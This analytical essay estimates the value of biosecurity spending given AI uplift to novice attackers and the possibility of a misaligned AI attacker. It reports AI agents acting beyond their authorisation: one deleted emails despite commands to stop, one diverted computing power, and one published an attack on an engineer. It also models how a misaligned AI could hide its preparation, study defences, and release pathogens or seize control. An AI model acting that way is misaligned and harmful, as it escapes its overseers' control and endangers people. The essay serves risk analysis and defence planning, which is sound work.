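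In this scenario, the number of people able to engineer a virus grows elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The risk grows by a smaller factor because Righetti assumed that the newcomers, most of whom lack a doctorate in laboratory biology, would be less likely to attempt an attack than people who have one. That assumption is hard to check because such attempts are very rare. His 90% ranges were wide and overlapped, running from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to 13% after it. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave slightly lower medians, of 0.1% before the change and 0.6% after it.

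### What happened in the laboratory

The forecasts depend on how much AI helps a beginner with physical work, which one large experiment has tested. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks.

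The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers turned off. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. This difference is far too small to show that LLMs hindered people, and there is no sign that LLMs helped them.

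The LLM group did somewhat better at parts of the process. On the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they took about six fewer days. They also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined the data from all five tasks. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1 and so is compatible with no benefit. For the three central tasks together, their estimate was 1.3.

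So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In Righetti's scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus. The trial showed no such gain, but its results are compatible with one. The upper end of the confidence interval for the main result is a success rate 2.62 times the internet group's, or about 17%, a gain of nearly 11 percentage points.

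Participants who used the LLMs heavily were also no more likely to succeed at growing cells than those who used them little, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Much laboratory skill involves recognising healthy cells and handling them without contaminating them, which is easier to learn from video than from text. The LLMs also made mistakes that beginners could not recognise, especially with DNA sequences.

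The trial provides little evidence about newer models. Participants spent most of their time with models available in June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the later weeks. Models released since then may make fewer errors with sequences, guide a beginner by video, or control laboratory equipment themselves. People are also getting more practice at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The result also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer, or to groups that divide the work between specialists. However, the trial may overstate what real attackers could do, because they would have to obtain materials and equip a laboratory, which the researchers did for the participants.

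Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the LLM group, and the virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Forecasters had therefore underestimated how soon AI would score highly on a written test and overestimated how often people would succeed in a laboratory. Both errors are easy to explain if good written answers do not readily give people laboratory skills. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a follow-up survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

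The forecasters said their median estimate for a large outbreak would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models had 25% of the LLM group succeeding, against 5% of the internet group. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, because an attacker must also want to kill, obtain the materials and avoid being caught. The forecasters did not expect an increase that large soon. Their median forecast for the LLM group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, though their record of forecasting AI progress gives little reason to rely on those dates.

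### Digital skills, and what developers report

AI has helped much more with work done on a computer. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the evidence up to 2026, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe a study in which beginners with LLMs were about four times as accurate on biological tasks as beginners with only the internet. On the virology test, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering in their own fields. Chan et al. conclude that AI does provide uplift, an increase in a person's ability to complete a harmful task, but mainly on digital tasks.

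This gap could close. AI systems have already written instructions that laboratory robots used to assemble DNA correctly, and a separate robotic system grows cells about as well as people do by hand. According to an analysis that Chan and colleagues also cite, trials like Hong's understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people suppose. If so, the digital results would be a better guide to future risk than the 5.2% and 6.6%.

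In 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most advanced model as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background who tried to make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models could help novices develop such weapons.

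These statements are a reason for caution, but not a basis for estimating N. A developer that cannot rule out uplift has not measured it, and the true effect could be anywhere from zero to large. The chance of an attack also depends on who is trying to carry one out, and developers see only what their models can do.

The increase might be smaller in relative terms for states and other well-resourced groups, because they already employ people who know how to do the work, but it might matter more. Chan and colleagues argue that even a modest improvement could be significant for a group with specialists, private data and automated laboratories. Neither the laboratory trial nor a model of lone attackers is evidence about such groups. Yet if any human attacker could cause extinction, it would more probably be one of these groups than a beginner using a chatbot.

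### Putting the increase into the formula

The tournament experts' 1% probably already includes some allowance for AI, so multiplying it by five would count that allowance twice. The tournament's forecasts were meant to take everything into account up to 2100, and many participants mentioned that technology would let more people make dangerous pathogens. Ord's figure probably includes some allowance for AI too, as does the 2008 survey to a lesser extent.

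Models 2 and 3 in the 2017 paper suit the exercise better because they leave out future technology. With C, L and R held fixed, multiplying N by five divides the cost per life-year by five. The table applies each increase to both models, assuming that the risk of extinction rises by the same factor as the quantity that researchers measured or forecast.

| Source of the increase | N multiplied by | Model 2 (laboratories) | Model 3 (power law) |
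|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, as published in 2017 | 1 | $31–$1,600 | $18–$50 |
| Hong and colleagues, typical task | 1.4 | $22–$1,100 | $13–$35 |
| Parry and colleagues, if a new trial finds fivefold uplift | 2.3 | $13–$690 | $8–$21 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI matches top virologists | 5 | $6–$320 | $4–$10 |
| Righetti, AI teaches and helps to plan | 6.7 | $5–$240 | $3–$8 |

Even the largest increase changes the results by less than a factor of ten. By comparison, the estimates within Model 2 span a factor of 50, and the tournament's biorisk experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of 100. Someone who finds biosecurity too expensive because they accept the superforecasters' view would need to believe AI had raised the risk by much more than even the largest increase to change their mind. If only people now alive count, a fivefold increase in the superforecasters' risk estimate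 lowers the cost per life-year from $630,000 to $125,000, which is still above the healthcare standard.

Safeguards could also undo much of the increase. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and their median forecast for a large epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that leading models stayed proprietary and were protected against attempts to bypass their safety rules, and that governments required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. On these numbers, the two measures would remove 68% of the total risk and nearly 90% of the risk that AI had added.

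That R is unusually large, and neither measure involves rebuilding the world's health systems. But the forecast assumes that the policies work as intended, and it is for outbreaks of 100,000 deaths. If developers and governments adopt the measures anyway, N for the next programme is only a third higher than it was without AI, so a funder who uses the fivefold figure will overestimate what the programme achieves.

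### From an outbreak to extinction

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that extinction risk rises in proportion to outbreak risk. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000. In Righetti's model, an attack that spreads widely kills 2.5 million people on his central estimate. The top of his range is 10 million, or about 0.1% of humanity. Multiplying the chance of such an attack by seven raises expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. This is a large loss, but it is well under 1% of the 3.3 million deaths a year that Bernstein and colleagues' figures imply for viruses that pass from animals to people.

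N can be split into two parts:

N = expected outbreaks in the century × share of outbreaks that end in extinction.

The number of outbreaks comes from the surveys about AI. A risk of 0.3% a year means an expected 0.3 outbreaks per century, and 1.5% a year means 1.5. The 2017 paper's laboratory model used a share of 1 in 10,000, but that was a guess about pandemics much larger than most of these outbreaks would be. If that share applies, N rises from 0.00003 to 0.00015, and the cost per life-year falls from $83 to $17.

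The share of outbreaks that cause extinction may change as the number of outbreaks changes. If AI mainly helps beginners copy known viruses, most of the additional outbreaks will be of diseases that cannot kill everyone. Suppose, as an invented example, that beginners account for a tenth of extinction risk and capable groups for the rest. If AI multiplies the risk from beginners by five and doesn't change the risk from capable groups, total extinction risk rises by only 40%, even if the number of outbreaks grows several times over.

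How long the increase lasts also matters, because the surveys were about the single year 2028, while the 2017 formula covers a century. If the risk is five times as high for 20 years and better defences then bring it back to its old level, N for the century is 1.8 times as high. The increase would be permanent only if AI kept helping attackers more than it helps the people who make vaccines and detect outbreaks.

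AI could also make the worst outbreaks worse. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rose from 14,000 a year to 50,000 when it included AI that helps find new viruses capable of causing an epidemic. Researchers have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, but Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which anyone had used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and shown that it worked. They point out that a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous. A pathogen has to reproduce in people, spread between them, cause severe disease and get past immunity and medicine, and each is a separate problem.

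If AI did solve them, the effect on N could be far greater than any in the table. With 1.5 outbreaks in a century, raising the share that end in extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the cost per life-year from $17 to $1.70. But R would probably be lower against such a capable designer, and if it fell from 1% to 0.1%, the cost would return to $17.

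## What changes when the attacker is a misaligned AI?

Biosecurity saves humanity from a misaligned AI only if the AI needs a pandemic to take control. Otherwise, the AI can switch to another method. The 2017 formula has no term for this possibility, and all four of its existing terms need revising for such an attacker.

People who fear a catastrophe from AI usually imagine that people will either use AI as a weapon or lose control of it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Evidence about how much chatbots help beginners or specialists bears on the first case. The second could happen without anyone intending harm.

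### The chance of an attack

Model 3 in the 2017 paper started from a historical rate of about one biological attack a year. No misaligned AI has attempted one, but that is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and even a 50% chance of an attack in each of those years would have left a 1 in 16 chance of seeing none. The systems of those years probably also lacked the means to carry one out. Estimating N therefore means judging how likely it is that someone will build a misaligned AI with both the means to cause a deadly pandemic and a reason to do so.

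*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, examines whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, but not whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, lists four requirements for such an AI. It would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running once people were gone. The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that developers could create an AI that meets them all, perhaps unintentionally.

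Three of the four requirements are abilities, and an AI advanced enough to have one of them would probably have the others. Multiplying a separate 10% probability for each requirement gives 1 in 10,000, which is therefore probably too low. If the abilities arrive together, with a single probability of 10%, and the objective also has a probability of 10%, the result is 1 in 100. RAND's list is useful for judging whether a particular AI is dangerous, but it doesn't supply a value for N.

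Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, estimated in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that the risk of human extinction from a biological catastrophe within our lifetimes is 1% to 3%. His estimate covers several causes, including state weapons programmes, terrorists and a rogue AI that releases engineered pathogens. It is therefore an upper limit on his N for misaligned AI, and adding it to a separate estimate of the risk from AI would count some pandemics twice.

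Losing control of an AI is also different from being attacked by one. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that computer viruses have long spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. It adds that researchers have described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

In 2026 several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acted without authorisation. Fortune (2026) describes one that published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another that deleted a Meta employee's emails while ignoring her commands to stop, and a third that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. In August The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reported on another that had sought internet access. These incidents show that agents already in use sometimes disobey people and take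 resources without permission, which makes it harder to argue that a more capable system never would. They do not show that any agent aimed to harm humanity or could have done so. Nate Soares, who fears that AI will go on to seize energy and computing power, told The Star, "We're not there yet". Nobody can calculate how often agents misbehave from a few reported cases without knowing how many ran without trouble.

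### After the first outbreak

If N is the number of attacks, L is the average loss per attack, which depends on how often an attack ends in extinction. The 2017 paper's fixed probabilities of extinction, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10, treat what happens after the first disaster as a matter of chance, but an AI that intended to kill everyone could continue the attack.

To cause extinction, a misaligned AI would probably have to do more than release a single pathogen. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off as soon as they recognised the danger. The AI would need to reach them too, at a time when the people who ran its data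 centres and power stations were dead or in hiding. According to RAND's report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The team could not determine whether the scenario presents a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

The probability that a pandemic leads to extinction therefore depends on the AI and is no longer a small constant. It could be close to zero for an AI that stops working when the electricity fails, and close to one for an AI with its own robots and power supply. Survivors would also be more vulnerable to later disasters, whether or not the AI was still running.

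Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and several colleagues have outlined an attack of this kind, in which an AI prepares in secret and then releases a highly contagious and lethal virus. Friendly AI systems might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing would take months or years, during which the attacker could release more viruses.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of this scenario in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 had enough detail for a cost estimate. Bengio's scenario specifies only that "a significant number of people could die", so they used the Black Death as a guide and assumed that 25% to 35% of the world's population would die, or 2 billion to 2.8 billion people. They valued each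 life at $50,000, a figure from a 2004 work by the jurist Richard Posner, and calculated a total of $100 trillion to $140 trillion, with a central estimate of $120 trillion.

The death toll is therefore based on an analogy with a medieval plague, and the $120 trillion cost estimate depends on an unusually low value per life. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million, the same deaths would cost about 280 times as much. Stix and colleagues also class the scenario as "bounded", meaning that people could contain the damage, though perhaps at great cost. That seems inconsistent with an attacker who keeps releasing viruses, so the $120 trillion is better read as the cost of the first outbreak alone.

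They put the cost of extinction at $543.5 trillion, only about 4.5 times as much. That is $68,000 for each person now alive, which leaves little or nothing for future generations. At 50 life-years per person, a pandemic that kills 30% of people causes the loss of about 120 billion life-years, and extinction causes the loss of 400 billion if only present people count. L is then about three times larger if the attacker kills everyone than if it kills 30%. With the 2017 paper's L of 10^16 for extinction, and assuming that survivors of the smaller disaster would rebuild, L is more than 80,000 times larger.

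### Defences that the attacker can study

The 2017 paper's R of 1% already allows for a human designer, but a misaligned AI might be better than any person at planning around defences. Much of what it would need to know about those defences is public. For example, governments announce what they stockpile.

An attacker who studies the defences also changes how much each addition to them is worth. Suppose vaccines cover nine of the ten virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, and a natural outbreak is equally likely to come from any of the ten. Each family covered adds ten percentage points to the share of natural outbreaks in which the vaccines help, bringing it to 90%. But the vaccines may not help at all against an attacker who knows which family is missing, so only covering that last family would improve protection against this attacker.

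Defences that work the same way against every pathogen leave fewer such gaps. Snyder-Beattie prefers them for the worst cases because he expects even vaccines developed in 100 days to arrive too late. He also notes that an attacker might design a pathogen to evade the immune response a vaccine produces.

An attacker that studied the defences would still not know everything. An AI could not rehearse a global pandemic, and a failed attempt might expose it while people could still shut it down. It would have to be confident of succeeding the first time, so a defence whose effects it could not predict might deter it altogether. But an AI that expected to become more capable could wait and attack once it no longer expected the defences to stop it.

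### Protection with a deadline

The 2017 paper spreads $250 billion over a century, as if an attack were equally likely in any year. If the danger from misaligned AI comes mainly in the next decade or two, protection completed after that would do little to reduce it. If a programme takes eight years to complete, and an attack is as likely to come before it is ready as after, the programme's expected benefit is halved and its cost per life-year doubles.

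During an ordinary pandemic, governments can do much of their most useful spending after the outbreak begins, as they did on COVID-19 vaccines. In the worst cases that Snyder-Beattie plans for, hardly anyone would be willing to leave home and the economy would be weeks from collapse. Factories could not then make more equipment at any price, so people would have to rely on what was already stored.

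A short period of danger would also make protection cheaper in one way, since a funder would not have to maintain it for a hundred years. At the 2017 paper's rate of $2.5 billion a year, ten years would cost $25 billion. If all the century's risk fell within those ten years and the programme removed the same share of it, each life-year saved would cost a tenth as much. But nobody knows when the ten years would start. Alignment research has a deadline too, because developers need its results before they build an AI that would be dangerous without them.

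### Will AI raise biological risk before lowering it?

The essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that we have less time to prepare than people think. It responds to the claim that humanity should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as soon as possible to protect us from engineered pandemics. According to the essay, an aligned superintelligence could provide this protection, but the risk will probably rise first.

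According to the essay, a scientist who wanted to kill everyone could not succeed today, because nobody knows enough biology. Without AI, humanity would probably learn enough within a hundred years. If AI compresses a century of research into a decade, someone could succeed by 2036, even if every AI refused to help with weapons, because general progress in biology also helps attackers. AI might reduce the risk from each discovery, but discoveries would come so quickly that governments would have far less time to respond to each new danger.

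The essay dismisses the question of whether attack or defence is easier, on the grounds that the ability to cause extinction is now roughly zero, so more knowledge can only raise it. This shows at most that the risk will increase. Estimating cost-effectiveness requires knowing how much it will increase, which depends on how quickly defences improve.

Several readers raised versions of this objection. One wrote that the essay assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the means of managing it. Another compared biology with computer security, where Anthropic's Mythos model can find flaws that attackers might exploit, but defenders can fix them first if they get access to the model even slightly earlier. A third reader agreed about computers but doubted that biology works the same way, and thought the United States was now less prepared for a pandemic than before COVID-19. The third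 reader's argument is stronger, because a company can send a software fix to millions of machines overnight, whereas each new vaccine still has to be tested in trials and manufactured.

The third reader also rejected the premise that nobody can cause extinction today. They guessed that some governments have been able to for decades but have had no reason to do it. If so, AI matters mainly because it could give the same ability to small groups that want to cause extinction, such as another Aum Shinrikyo.

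The same reader accused people who make this argument of an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning they hold one claim to a standard they apply to nothing else. The reader estimated that the internet at least quadrupled the risk of a deliberately made pandemic, yet hardly anyone would say it should have been shut down in 1995. The reader suspected that the essay was really written to stop AI for other reasons. This is a fair challenge to anyone who cites biological risk as enough reason to halt AI. It has no bearing on whether the risk is rising, and a fourfold increase from the internet would itself be a reason to spend more on defence.

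Another reader agreed with most of the analysis but thought it considered only how fast AI advances, and not what people choose to use it for. Developers could train systems to watch for early signs of weapons work or an outbreak, and governments could adopt them first. The reader expected this to delay the problem for a long time but not solve it permanently. If that is right, some of the most useful biosecurity spending may be on AI.

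The essay also argues that AI adds the least biological risk in the futures where the risk of an AI takeover is highest. People could misuse AI-driven biology only after AI can speed up research and before a superintelligence controls enough to prevent misuse. If that period is short, there is little time for human attackers to act or for anyone to solve alignment.

### Displacement

When a defence blocks one method of attack, the attacker may switch to another, which is called displacement. Displacement does little to reduce the value of a biosecurity programme when the attackers are human. A terrorist who cannot make a virus may use explosives instead, but explosives cannot end humanity. A misaligned AI, however, could switch to a method that is just as bad as the one that was blocked.

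Let p be the probability that a misaligned AI attempts to destroy or disempower humanity this century. In a share b of those attempts, the AI would fail without a pandemic. In the rest it has some other route that works. Defences defeat a share r of the pandemics it causes. Suppose, to begin with, that a pandemic always succeeds if nothing stops it, so that every attempt succeeds when there are no defences. Then

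risk without defences = p

risk with defences = p × [(1 − b) + b × (1 − r)] = p × (1 − b × r)

absolute risk reduction = p × b × r.

Here b is the share of the risk that defences can remove, like φ in Jones's model. Even perfect defences (r = 1) leave a risk of p × (1 − b).

In a hypothetical example, misaligned AIs make 100 attempts, each beginning with a pandemic, and defences defeat half of the pandemics. If b is 10%, the AI succeeds in another way in 45 of those 50 cases, so the defences save humanity in five. If b is 80%, they save humanity in 40. Counting only defeated pandemics would make the defences look equally successful in both scenarios.

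Of the three terms, b matters most when a funder chooses between biosecurity and alignment research. Alignment research works by lowering p, so both programmes are worth more when p is high, and p largely cancels in the comparison. Researchers can test parts of r, for example by measuring how much a respirator filters, but they can't test b, and spending on biosecurity does little to change it.

An AI that would use a pandemic may also be able to use another method, so b is not the same as the share of attempts in which an AI would use a pandemic. For the same reason, we can't determine b from a list of published scenarios. Stix and colleagues priced 12 scenarios, of which two are engineered pandemics and four end in human extinction, but they sorted them by outcome because most involved several causes that they could not separate.

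An attacker can use several methods at once without making b smaller. The RAND team thought a capable attacker might combine methods, and The Sociable quotes their example of a pathogen paired with nuclear strikes on the survivors. If neither would be enough alone, stopping the pathogen stops the whole attack, so the attempt counts towards b. Displacement is a problem only when one method can replace another.

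b can also depend on when the AI discovers that its pandemic will fail. If it knows in advance, it can choose another method. If it finds out after the release, it has lost the advantage of surprise, and people may shut it down before it can try anything else. Even a switch made in advance might take years, for example if the AI first had to acquire more robots, and developers could use that time to discover the problem. The formula doesn't count this delay as a benefit of the programme.

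However, the formula exaggerates the benefit in another way. Some pandemics would not cause an existential catastrophe even with no new defences, perhaps because isolated communities survived and later regained control. Stopping those pandemics would save many lives but would not prevent an existential catastrophe. p × b × r is therefore strictly an upper limit, unless b counts only attempts that succeed with a pandemic and fail without one.

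### Would an AI need a pandemic?

The best argument for a large b is that a biological attack requires little industry. A pathogen reproduces itself, so an attack could begin with a small amount of material. The alternatives that Vermeer's team studied at RAND are far more demanding. The team found that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either. Far more potent greenhouse gases could, but only if an AI arranged the production of a few hundred million tonnes without anyone stopping it. A misaligned AI with few resources might therefore have no way to cause extinction other than a pathogen.

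A pandemic would also remove human resistance early. People who are ill or sheltering at home cannot easily find a rogue AI or shut down the data centres it runs on, so a plan that would otherwise fail could succeed. Wiblin suggests that an AI could also make a biological weapon and get its way by threatening humanity with it, without releasing anything. Good defences would make such a threat less frightening, and those cases would count towards b too.

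But RAND looked only for ways to kill every person, whereas p includes attempts to take control and leave people alive. Taking control usually requires much less killing. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed roughly a thousand. An AI that could take over military or financial systems, or win enough people to its side, might never need a pathogen. Soares, in The Star, worries about AI agents enlisting people who trust them. Once an AI had control, it could kill people later by any method. RAND's finding that extinction is difficult is therefore weak evidence that b is large, especially for an AI far more capable than people, which might also find methods that no study has considered.

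A less capable AI has a different reason to avoid a pandemic, because it needs people to run the power stations, make the chips and replace the parts that fail. An AI that understood this and wanted to keep running would not kill them until machines could do the work. This argument affects p as well as b, since it gives such an AI a reason not to attempt extinction at all. It does not apply to an AI that misjudges how much it needs people, or one whose goals do not require it to survive.

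Taken together, these arguments suggest that b depends mostly on how capable the AI is when it acts:

| Position of the AI | Reason to avoid a deadly pandemic | Other routes to control | Likely b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs human workers | Strong | Few | High, but with few attempts |
| Can run without people but cannot yet overpower them | Weak | Few | High |
| Can overpower people in several ways | Weak, but it has less need of one | Many | Low |

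Most of biosecurity's benefit comes in the stage shown in the middle row, which might last for years or never happen. An AI could learn to manipulate governments long before robots can maintain a power grid. It would then have other ways to take control while it still needed human workers.

An AI in the middle row would probably also design less effective pathogens than a more advanced one, so r should be higher where b is high. Suppose, in another invented example, that 10% of attempts come from the middle row, with a b of 90% and an r of 50%, and the other 90% come from the bottom row, where both are 10%. Of all catastrophes, defences then prevent 4.5% through the middle row and 0.9% through the bottom row, or 5.4% in total. Multiplying the average b of 18% by the average r of 14% would give only 2.5%. Someone who estimates b and r separately may therefore undervalue biosecurity by about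 half.

If AI progress is slow, AI may spend years in the middle row, which raises b and leaves time to build defences. Those years would also be available to human attackers, many of whom the same defences would stop. If AI passes through the middle row in a few months, most attempts will come from systems with other options, and a stockpile that takes eight years to build will probably not be ready.

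## Which defences would still work against pathogens an AI designed?

Respirators and air filters would probably keep most of their value against an AI-designed pathogen, because they stop particles whatever the particles contain. Vaccines, surveillance and checks on DNA orders would lose more, because each depends on recognising features of the pathogen that a capable designer can change. The 2017 paper's 1% figure for R was a guess about health systems, so it is a poor guide to a programme built on masks and filters.

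| Defence | How it works | What it needs to know about the pathogen | When it acts | Cost | Loss of value against a capable, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger health systems | Staff diagnose, isolate and nurse patients | Its symptoms and how it spreads | Days to weeks after people fall ill | $1.9–3.4 billion a year worldwide | Large |
| Vaccines and drugs | Prepare the immune system, or jam the pathogen's working parts | Its structure, in detail | 100 days at the very best | $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year for spare vaccine capacity | Large for stocks made in advance, smaller for products designed afterwards |
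| Early detection | Laboratories look for pathogens in patients or sewage | Its genetic sequence, or what normal samples contain | Often after many people are infected | Over $500 million for pathogen sequencing in the US | Moderate |
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers refuse dangerous orders | Its sequence, or what the sequence does | Before anyone makes the pathogen | Software and staff at suppliers | Moderate to large |
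| Respirators | Filter the air that a person breathes | Only that it travels through the air | The same day, if people already have them | $10 per person for 20 years, if the price falls | Small |
| Protected buildings | Filters, vapours or ultraviolet light clean indoor air | Almost nothing | Days to weeks, if materials are at hand | Low for improvised filters, higher for lamps | Small |

The ratings in the last column are judgements, since nobody has tested these defences against an AI-designed pathogen.

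### Defences that have to recognise the pathogen

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie says that scientists in Wuhan sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first cluster of cases. In Seattle, he says, the virus arrived at the height of flu season, and clinics sent patients home untested because they seemed to have flu. Doctors react more slowly to an illness that looks familiar than to one that looks strange, so the value of a health system depends partly on which pathogen the attacker chooses. In the worst cases, nurses would also need protection themselves before they could treat anyone.

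Vaccines are also slow to develop. An international effort called the 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new virus. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days, even with two decades of research on related viruses. Snyder-Beattie points out that the omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks. If a new virus spread that fast, even a 100-day vaccine would arrive about eight weeks after most people had caught it.

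Making vaccines in advance avoids the delay, but defenders have to guess which pathogen to prepare for. Snyder-Beattie estimates that vaccinating a country against one virus can cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as making the virus. A defender who tries to vaccinate against every possible pathogen will therefore run out of money long before the attacker does.

He is more hopeful about medicines that researchers design after an attack. Anything that copies itself has to take in materials and run delicate machinery. In principle, a molecule could jam that machinery without harming the patient, which he calls the "wrench hypothesis". The defender moves second and can jam ten parts at once, while the pathogen can adapt only by evolving. But the hypothesis is about what advanced technology might eventually do. Researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine for 40 years without success, and neither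 Wiblin nor Snyder-Beattie could name a new antibiotic or antiviral developed within a year against an unfamiliar disease.

Detection could lose less of its value, depending on the method laboratories use. Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, argues that the US government's sequencing programme, which looks for variants of known pathogens in samples from patients, cannot detect an AI-designed sequence unlike anything in nature. That is a fair criticism of tests that look for a particular virus, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can flag whatever is unfamiliar. Wiblin suggests that a wholly artificial protein would be easy to spot, and Snyder-Beattie agrees that it might be, if programmers write the software to look for it.

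The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that Open Philanthropy funds, sequences sewage in this way. By the end of 2025 it expected to be able to notice a new pathogen before 1% of a population had caught it (up to 3.3 million people in the United States). Noticing it at 0.1% would take about ten times as much sequencing and cost roughly ten times as much. This would gain ten days if cases double every three days, and more than three months if they double every month, because a tenfold rise in infections takes 3.3 doublings. The extra sequencing therefore gains the most time against slow, hidden infections, which doctors are also the most likely to miss. For an outbreak with obvious symptoms, Snyder-Beattie expects ordinary methods in hospitals to work better.

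Screening DNA orders is the earliest defence, since somebody still has to obtain physical material to make a pathogen that an AI has designed. But most screening software compares orders with a list of known dangers, and in 2025 researchers found that some of it missed toxins that AI had redesigned. Nabi reports that updated software caught 97% of them, though the researchers warned that entirely new sequences might still get through. Chan and colleagues recommend checking what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles, and sharing information between suppliers so that each company can see which orders others have refused.

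Screening's other weakness is coverage. Members of an industry group with about 80% of the world's capacity screen voluntarily, but nobody verifies that they do. US rules have applied only to buyers with federal research money. A 2025 executive order called for replacement rules within 90 days, but the government had not issued them by February 2026. A bill in the Senate would make screening compulsory. A law would stop careless attackers, who might otherwise use a supplier that doesn't screen. But an attacker able to compare all suppliers would need only one with weak screening, so R for screening depends more on the worst supplier than on the average one.

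### The four-part plan

Snyder-Beattie's team at Open Philanthropy has proposed a plan with four parts, which he calls pillars:

1. Personal protective equipment, mainly respirators, for people who have to go out.
2. Buildings with clean air, where people can take the respirators off.
3. Detection, so that an infection cannot spread unnoticed.
4. Medical treatments or vaccines, which would eventually let people return to normal life.

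The first three defences provide time for the fourth. Prevention remains his "Plan A", and his programme spent most of its 2025 budget on it. The four defences are for use if prevention fails, which might happen because of a single mistake or one determined attacker.

He chose simple physical protection because all pathogens are too small to break through a wall or a filter, or to shield themselves from heat, ultraviolet light and harsh chemicals. He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes, with an attacker who can infect the first. The defender may be unable to save that person, but can put up walls between the other boxes. A better pathogen doesn't help the attacker much, because the walls work regardless of its biology.

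According to Wiblin, the team thinks the plan could cut the risk from the worst biological catastrophes by at least half. That is an R of at least 50%, compared with 1% for health systems in the 2017 paper. The two estimates are compatible because the programmes are so different, but the 50% is a judgement that no published calculation supports.

That figure is demanding. Suppose success requires respirators to reach people in time, people to wear them properly, power and food supplies to hold out, and researchers to find a treatment before the equipment fails. If these four requirements were independent, each would need about an 84% chance of being met for the plan to succeed half the time. At 60% each, R would be 13%. Snyder-Beattie replies that many threats would not require all four pillars, which is true of a disease that dies out once people stop infecting each other. Even 13% would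 be far higher than the 2017 assumption.

### What it would cost to give everyone a respirator

Snyder-Beattie has in mind an elastomeric respirator, which is made of a flexible material such as silicone and seals against the face. One costs about $50 in a shop. He is reasonably confident that mass production, with cheaper silicone and a simpler design, could bring this down to $10, and he hopes for $5. Tests suggest it would last 20 years in storage.

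At $10, protection costs 50 cents per person per year. A stock for 330 million Americans would cost $3.3 billion, or $165 million a year. Snyder-Beattie compares this with the $10 billion a year that he says the United States spends on missile defence. Wiblin's summary of the interview quotes him as saying that the stockpile would be 1% of that cost. The figure is closer to 1.7%, or about 8% at today's shop price. The government would also have to pay the full $3.3 billion upfront. None of this changes his conclusion that the stockpile is cheap by the standards of national defence.

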